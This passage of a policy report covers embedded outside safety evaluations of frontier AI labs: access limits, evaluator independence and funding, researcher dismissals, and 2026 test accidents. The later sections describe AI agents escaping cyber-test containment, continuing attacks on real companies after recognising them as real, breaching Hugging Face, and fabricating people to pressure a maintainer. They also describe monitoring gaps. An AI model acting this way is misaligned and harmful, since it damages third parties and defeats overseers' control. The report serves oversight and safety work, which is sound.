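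Several AI safety researchers say that these terms fall well short of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

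The limits on conversation are probably the most serious. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance. An employee who is worried about a manager's decision may therefore say nothing. Approved staff can still explain how a system works, but they may not be the ones who know it has failed.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance, but he also knows firsthand what the earlier evaluators needed. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argued that they did not meet the September commitment. He noted that OpenAI's announcement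 linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord on AI and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request an official statement about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

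The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. Slack, for example, mixes safety discussions with personal matters and business plans, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that such channels are hard to open selectively. OpenAI could begin with the channels its safety teams use. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why the terms fall short of the promise, because anyone can compare "employee-like" with what employees have. Apollo's own title for the project, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes it more accurately.

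Apollo's limits may matter less for its task. It can investigate training incentives without much help from OpenAI's staff, because it can query checkpoints, study what training rewarded and read the model's reasoning where records exist. Discovering a danger outside the four agreed claims would be much harder. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.

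### Control over publication and trade secrets

Developers fear that evaluators will carry valuable knowledge to their competitors. METR, for example, will be working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even without copying any files, a staff member who learned at one company that an expensive training method had failed could save the other months of work with a casual remark.

Several precautions can reduce this danger. A developer can require evaluators to use its own devices, record what they open and check the notes they take away. An organisation that works for rival developers can use separate teams. Evaluators can also agree not to join a competitor for a time. Similarly, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a developer's own employees may be free to move directly to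 a rival, so an evaluator under tight restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than they do.

Legal exposure is harder to limit by contract. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could also order the release of an evaluator's findings. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. An evaluator can promise to tell the developer about such an order where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it can't promise to keep the material secret.

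Researchers and evaluators have the opposite worry, that companies will use confidentiality to control what the public learns. Before the new programme, Anthropic could veto several of METR's reviews of its risk reports, but did not. It has now given up that power over METR's embedded team, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports.

How much this changes will depend on how broad the categories are. Amodei's proposal in September would have let a developer remove "commercially sensitive" information, which could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models. Customer data and details of model design are narrower categories, but removing them could still exclude important evidence if, for example, a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR could then say that evidence had been removed and that it disagreed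 with the decision, but readers would have to trust METR's account without seeing the evidence.

The objection to trade-secret claims is strongest when the secret is also the evidence of danger. A developer can often withhold the details and still publish the finding. For instance, it might remove a training run's settings but keep the statement that the run rewarded deception. If it can't separate the two, the evaluator could show the full evidence to the board. *Embedded Assessments* already recommends taking serious concerns to the board or a similar body, and the company has no competitive reason to keep secrets from its own directors.

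### What six people can cover

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

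Krell is right if an audit means checking everything. In Anthropic's own search for security incidents, described earlier, one person would have needed about 85 years to read the transcripts the company selected for closer review, and six people would have needed about 14. A team of six can read only a sample and use AI to search the rest.

Random sampling is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.1% of all transcripts. If there are 10 million transcripts, there could still be nearly 10,000 cases. Even one could matter if it involved an agent copying itself out of the company, so evaluators would do better to concentrate on agents with dangerous permissions than to sample all activity equally.

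A narrower job looks more feasible. *Embedded Assessments* divides its three recommended areas into eight targets, such as the coverage of monitors or the strength of sandboxes. If each target took six person-weeks, a team of six could assess all eight in eight weeks, leaving five weeks of every quarter to write a report, check repairs and follow up surprises. A serious incident could use up those five weeks, and the six person-weeks are an assumption. But the assumption isn't wildly optimistic, because METR's first assessment at Anthropic took one person three weeks and dealt with most of two of those targets for part of the company's systems.

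Apollo has 24 person-months at OpenAI, or six for each of its four claims, which is far more than evaluators usually get before a release. But the number of evaluators is only part of the difficulty, because embedded evaluators still have to decide what good monitoring of an AI agent looks like. Two resident inspectors can do useful work at a nuclear plant partly because they have detailed rules to check the plant against.

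Larger teams would quickly use up the supply of evaluators. Based on the staff estimates from January 2026, a team of six would be 12% to 29% of METR's staff and 30% to 40% of Apollo's. Both organisations may have grown since, but evaluators who spend months inside one developer can't test another's models in that time. Google, Meta and xAI would also need teams if they set up similar programmes.

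The programmes are too new to judge by their results. METR published three relevant pieces between the start of Anthropic's programme and 23 November, but none came from the six-person team. Two reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and the third summarised the summer pilot at OpenAI. Apollo has not announced when its work at OpenAI will begin. Even if the work started on the day it was announced, it would run until mid-March 2027. METR's team at Anthropic would publish its first report by mid-January if it followed the quarterly schedule that *Embedded Assessments* recommends.

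## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Even an evaluator with good access and enough staff may soften its criticism if the developer chooses and pays it, because the developer can also replace it. In an invented example, an evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it would cost the evaluator $1.5 million on average.

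An evaluator that refuses a developer's money has to pay its staff some other way, and it still needs the developer's permission to access the model. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reported, but Anthropic still controlled its access. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be tactful if it hopes to be invited back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers, who work without a uniform set of rules.

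### Financial, commercial and personal ties

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways an evaluator can lose its independence. The most obvious is financial, because many evaluators are small enough that regular contracts from one developer can make up much of their income.

Commercial ties arise when the evaluator does other business with the developer. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the firm ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

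Individual evaluators may have personal ties to the developer, such as owning its shares, receiving bonuses linked to its results, or hoping for a job there. Some of the people best able to test AI models used to work for the companies that make them, and they often can't sell their shares in those companies until some time after they leave.

Removing one kind of tie between an evaluator and an AI company may leave others in place. For example, a foundation can pay the evaluator's staff while some of them still own shares in a company they assess.

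### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide strong evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. On paper, the scheme had safeguards: the regulator recertified auditors every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

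*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had not worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants on unannounced visits and found that 59% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with the 7% auditors had reported. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of their figures fell just below it.

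The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

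False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Better auditors can't explain all of this improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and those firms reported more violations at plants in the new system than at the others.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because it roughly halves if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

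The experiment tested all the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers also warn that two years may be too short to reveal every problem, since the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

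### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results suggest that certificates and rotation are not enough on their own, because the auditors who filed false reports were already subject to both. They also suggest that the fee has to cover the actual cost of the work, since an evaluator paid for three days of testing will probably stop after three days, even if the contract requires more.

Repeat checks are harder to do for AI than for air pollution. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same instrument. A second team can rerun an AI test if it has the same checkpoint, harness and budget, but its result may differ even if both teams acted honestly. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that the sources of variation multiply as testers move from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents. A judgement that the risk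 of catastrophe is "low" is not based on an instrument reading.

Weaker checks make it more important to remove the reward for a soft report. In the example above, a soft report was worth $1.5 million to the evaluator. If a second team rechecks 20% of reports and always notices a softened one, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 million to make softening unprofitable. If the second team notices only half of them, the penalty has to exceed $15 million, three times the value of the contract. But if the developer can't end the contract, the gain from a soft report might fall to $100,000, and a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough even with the weaker check.

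Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm if accuracy is judged by agreement with a second team, because an evaluator would then have a reason to guess what that team will conclude and to leave out unusual concerns. It would be safer to base pay on things someone can check, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the transcripts support its figures.

Random assignment needs a larger supply of evaluators than the AI field has. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same job. The few qualified AI evaluators specialise, so a random draw might send biosecurity experts to inspect a system for monitoring AI agents. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when that is so.

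The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations is legal power. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they filed no audit, yet about 30% of those in the study failed to file one each year. AI developers mostly admit evaluators by choice, so a body that assigned evaluators would also need the authority to make developers admit them.

### Where the money comes from now

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on independent evaluation: "the problem, as always, is money". Evaluators currently have four main sources of funding.

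With direct fees, the developer pays the evaluator as it would pay a vendor. This arrangement is quick to set up and can fund large teams, but it creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove. A fixed fee paid in advance is safer than one the developer can withhold after reading the report.

Model credits let evaluators use a developer's models without paying the normal price. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 in credits. An evaluator that refuses fees but relies on free credits still depends on the developer for something it would struggle to replace.

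Philanthropy pays for much of the non-profit work. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors may have interests too. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but donors or friendships could still influence it. It could address some of this concern by publishing a list of its main donors and its staff's holdings in AI companies.

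Governments fund public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These bodies don't depend on fees from developers, but they are exposed to changes in government policy. Public money may also be combined with company money, as at Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, where OpenAI and Anthropic could end up providing two-thirds of the funds.

### Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator has become the main test case for commercial ties. Anthropic announced it on 18 September 2026 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These investments are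 not fees paid by Anthropic to Accenture.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help organisations adopt its Claude models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to do this. Accenture therefore earns more if customers trust Claude, but Faculty might find a fault that makes them trust it less. Accenture's similar partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days earlier, makes it less dependent on Anthropic but also gives it a stake in OpenAI's success.

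On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Tom's Guide says a group of evaluators wrote a letter with the same condition on commercial business. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, which are probably the same ones.

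Accenture appears to meet the first condition, since Anthropic doesn't own or govern it. It does not seem to meet the second while the joint business group exists. It may meet the third, since nothing public suggests that its pay depends on its findings. The signatories did not rule out ordinary fees, so Anthropic's direct funding is compatible with their conditions, but Accenture's other business with the company is harder to reconcile with them.

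Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. It said it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Until better arrangements exist, Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different funding, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The agreement with Accenture is not exclusive for either company.

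Urgency is a fair reason to pay someone now, since no pooled fund is ready and the non-profits are small, but it doesn't explain why the first choice had to be a business partner. Several evaluators would help most if their work overlapped. If METR repeated a sample of Faculty's tests, readers could see whether Faculty, the paid evaluator, had been more lenient. Readers can't make that comparison if each evaluator examines a different part of the company.

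### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people the developer employs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also referred to a breach beyond what the researchers had described, but did not specify it.

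The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the records of the attack. He denies passing on confidential information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

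The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post by Balesni, who wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and says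 she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the newspaper it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company can reasonably insist on approved channels for its most valuable secrets, or use such a rule as a pretext. The effect on evaluators may be much the same either way. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, and an employee with that fear is unlikely to tell METR that a monitor was switched off.

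The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to break with METR, but so far it has not. METR published its summary of the summer pilot on 22 October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. They could list approved channels and off-limits subjects, and require written reasons for any punishment. A board committee could review cases involving an evaluator, so that the managers under assessment don't decide them alone.

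### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | No single developer could cut off an evaluator's income | Contributors may all prefer mild reports, and the developer may still choose the evaluator |
| Assignment by a third body | A developer couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one | Too few evaluators, and no power to enter unless the law or a contract provides it |
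| Accreditation | Unqualified evaluators couldn't do the work, and dishonest ones could lose it | The incentive to please the client |
| Cooling-off periods | A job with the developer would be a weaker temptation | Fees, other business, and shares from an earlier job |
| The open letter's conditions | No ownership, other significant business or pay that depends on findings | Ordinary fees, and the developer's choice of evaluator |

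Companies have pooled money for inspections before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the origin of the TÜV inspection bodies. Because the association insured the boilers, it presumably had its own reason to find faults. An AI fund run by the developers would lack that incentive. If five developers contributed equally, one that left in anger would take away only 20% of the money, but all five could still cut off funding to an evaluator they disliked, so the fund would need managers whom the developers couldn't remove and contributions fixed for several years.

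Having a third body assign the evaluator addresses the conflict more directly. Of the remedies in the table, the Gujarat experiment tested only this one and pooled pay, both as part of a package. The body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, exclude those with conflicts and choose among the rest. If a list had only two or three names, the choice might often be easy to predict, but the developer still couldn't reject an evaluator for being strict. Such a body would naturally be part of a government. In the United States, however, CNBC reported that President Trump intended to leave the companies largely to police themselves.

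Some governments are already moving towards registers of auditors, but accreditation is better at guaranteeing competence than honesty. Cooling-off periods deal with one personal tie, the prospect of working for the developer, but a researcher who can't join a developer for a year after assessing it may prefer not to become an evaluator. The period could be longer for those who lead an assessment than for those who only run its tests.

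The open letter's conditions are the easiest to adopt immediately, because a developer can apply them when it signs a contract. It could also appoint the evaluator for several years, pay in advance and give up the right to end the contract because of a finding. None of this needs a new institution. It is harder to agree on what counts as "significant" other business. A simple test would be to publish the evaluator's total earnings from the developer and the share that comes from evaluation.

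## Accidents and security when tests are shared with outsiders

Even an independent evaluator can lose a developer's secrets, because everyone with access to an unreleased model or a company's training methods is another target for thieves. Tests can also harm uninvolved people. For example, a model meant to attack a simulated network may attack real ones if the developer and the tester each assume that the other has disconnected it from the internet.

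### Secrets and models held outside the company

METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four levels. The lowest is already published material, and the next is unpublished results and keys for public models. The third includes results from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys for models that are unreleased or lack their normal safeguards. The highest covers business secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the upper two levels behind information barriers that prevent researchers from opening material they don't need.

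In March 2026, a METR researcher without access to the upper levels put a tool for running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The login check failed silently and left the tool open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key for public models and, over three weeks, used credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages from large evaluations.

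In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. Around the same time, a fault in its public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. The database should have held nothing above the second level, but it contained some output from sensitive models. METR took the viewer down after the tip, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the fault. The hackers had tried the viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or read anything private.

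As far as METR knows, nobody took data from the upper two levels in either incident. This is METR's own account, although its security consultants checked the findings on the March theft. The barriers worked in March, when the thief got only a key to public models. They had failed before the May incident because sensitive material was in the wrong database, and METR was lucky that the hackers missed it. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, added spending alerts where it can, and hired a security lead.

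An outsider who gains access to a dangerous model can do more harm than one who runs up a bill. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could attack computer systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group used the model that same day, partly because one of them was a contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went further. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off access once it learns of a leak, but it has no such remedy when a training secret leaks.

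### The test accidents of 2026

In "capture the flag", the usual cybersecurity exercise, a model with reduced safeguards has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, models from four developers left such exercises and attacked real systems during tests involving Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.5. The table compares these cases with one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and with OpenAI's in-house accident.

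| Models tested | Who built the environment | Who ran the model | Who was watching | What failed | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic models, from April | Irregular | Anthropic, working with Irregular | No effective live monitoring | Internet left open after a misunderstanding | Anthropic, 23–24 July |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Irregular | No effective live monitoring | Internet left open; fictional target shared a real site's name | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
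| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Meta, working with Irregular | Not disclosed | Internet left open by mistake | Meta confirmed it in early August |
| Google's Gemini, in May | Irregular | Irregular | Not disclosed | Model reached real companies' systems | Google confirmed it after the other three |
| Seven models in 122 runs, 25–28 July | AISI | AISI | General security monitoring | Internet open on purpose, with no rules for its use | AISI's security team, 28 July |
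| OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Monitors of reasoning not running | Models broke out; staff had missed earlier signs | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its models on 20 July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Irregular cases. In its instructions, Anthropic incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

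Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, and within about an hour 15 real systems had run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

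Less is public about the incidents at Meta and Google. Meta told Reuters that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). The model also changed that company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository.

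Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward, an outside expert quoted by The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters to the companies the models broke into, because each had its own damage to repair.

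Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so staff who read a random sample of transcripts would probably miss them. Ordinary security software doesn't help much either, because it flags the attacks the model is supposed to make, so a useful monitor has to distinguish permitted targets from others.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

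Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor way to compare the models because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. A tester that runs several companies' models at once therefore has to isolate them from each other as well as from the outside world.

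### Outsourced and in-house accidents compared

Outsourcing does not seem to have been the main cause, since the accident in OpenAI's in-house tests was at least as serious as the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found previously unknown flaws in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The isolation was stronger than in the Irregular cases, where the internet connection was open, but nobody was watching the models' reasoning in either place.

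OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitors might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

Hard or impossible tasks were another common factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Errors in some of AISI's instructions led agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules when they had the information they needed.

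Responsibility can also be unclear inside one company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that behaviour was. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet.

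Outsourcing made some things worse. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of the environment, and neither checked it well enough to notice. Discovery was also slow. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but the company found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic identified all three on Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the victims on Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If Irregular is right that the cases had one cause, noticing the first could have prevented many of the rest. Because several developers used the same vendor, one error put all of them at risk.

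AISI, an outside tester that controlled the whole exercise, stopped everything within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days. Having one organisation in charge probably makes it easier to stop a test, but only if someone is monitoring it. Nobody has published how many in-house and outsourced tests ran safely, so these cases can't show which arrangement has the lower accident rate.

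Poor containment is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Both faults would remain if a developer moved the tests in-house.

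### What developers and testers have changed

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

- **Isolation.** The test runs without internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
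- **A trial of the environment.** The tester first has the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one. The tester also confirms that the task can be solved in principle, because a model given an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it.
- **Explicit limits.** The instructions list permitted targets, actions and connections. They should order the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.
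- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that has the agreed scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

These rules address the known failures well, but they conflict with testers' need for realism and time. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it, and Anthropic allows this if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, so a full day spent checking the environment would take a third to a half of that. A developer that adds these checks without extending the deadline will probably get a weaker test or a careless check.

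AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review and formed a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to make clearer agreements with customers about each set-up, recheck fictional names before each run and produce a white paper on safe testing.

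OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, OpenAI also promised to review its terms for outside testing, including isolation, how credentials are handled, and who must be told about an incident. Information about most of these changes comes from the organisations' own reports of what they have done or intend to do.

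In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

### Who does what in one outsourced test

Suppose a developer hires a vendor to test whether an unreleased model can attack a company network. The model stays on the developer's servers, while the simulated network is on the vendor's. The two could divide the duties like this:

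| Duty | Who is responsible | Who provides the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | The developer writes down the permitted targets, actions and connections | The vendor confirms in writing that its environment matches |
| Check the isolation | The vendor tests the environment before every evaluation | The developer repeats the test itself |
| Monitor the run | The vendor watches actions and network traffic live | The developer watches the model's reasoning on its own servers |
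| Stop the run | Either side, alone and at once | Both must agree before it restarts |
| Inform those affected | The vendor, because the attack came from its network | The developer, if the vendor has not done so within 24 hours |

The developer should repeat the isolation test rather than rely on a signed form, which would only have recorded the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Each side also needs a named person on duty for as long as the model is running. If the vendor's monitor reports an unknown connection, the vendor's person on duty stops the test before investigating. The vendor then calls the developer and, the same day, warns every other customer that uses the environment. It can do this without naming the developer whose model caused the alert.

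An independent evaluator would define the scope itself, but the developer could still insist on isolation and monitoring. If the developer can also stop a run, it could use that power to end an embarrassing test. To prevent this, the developer should give its reason for stopping a test in writing, and the evaluator should be free to publish that the developer stopped it.

The contract also has to specify who pays for damage to others. The Record reported in August that questions of legal liability and disclosure remained unanswered. A small evaluator could not cover a large claim, so a developer that wants a small evaluator to test a dangerous model may have to accept most of the liability or buy insurance for both.

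## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Laws and public commitments determine whether a developer has to use outsiders, while a contract can divide the work once it has decided to use them. Some of these laws and commitments concern testing the model, which requires people who understand the danger and can get the best performance out of it. Others concern auditing, which checks whether the developer did what the law or its own policy required. Auditors work mostly from records and interviews, so a firm that is good at auditing may not know how to test whether a model could help someone work with pathogens.

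### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language article on the law's enforcement.

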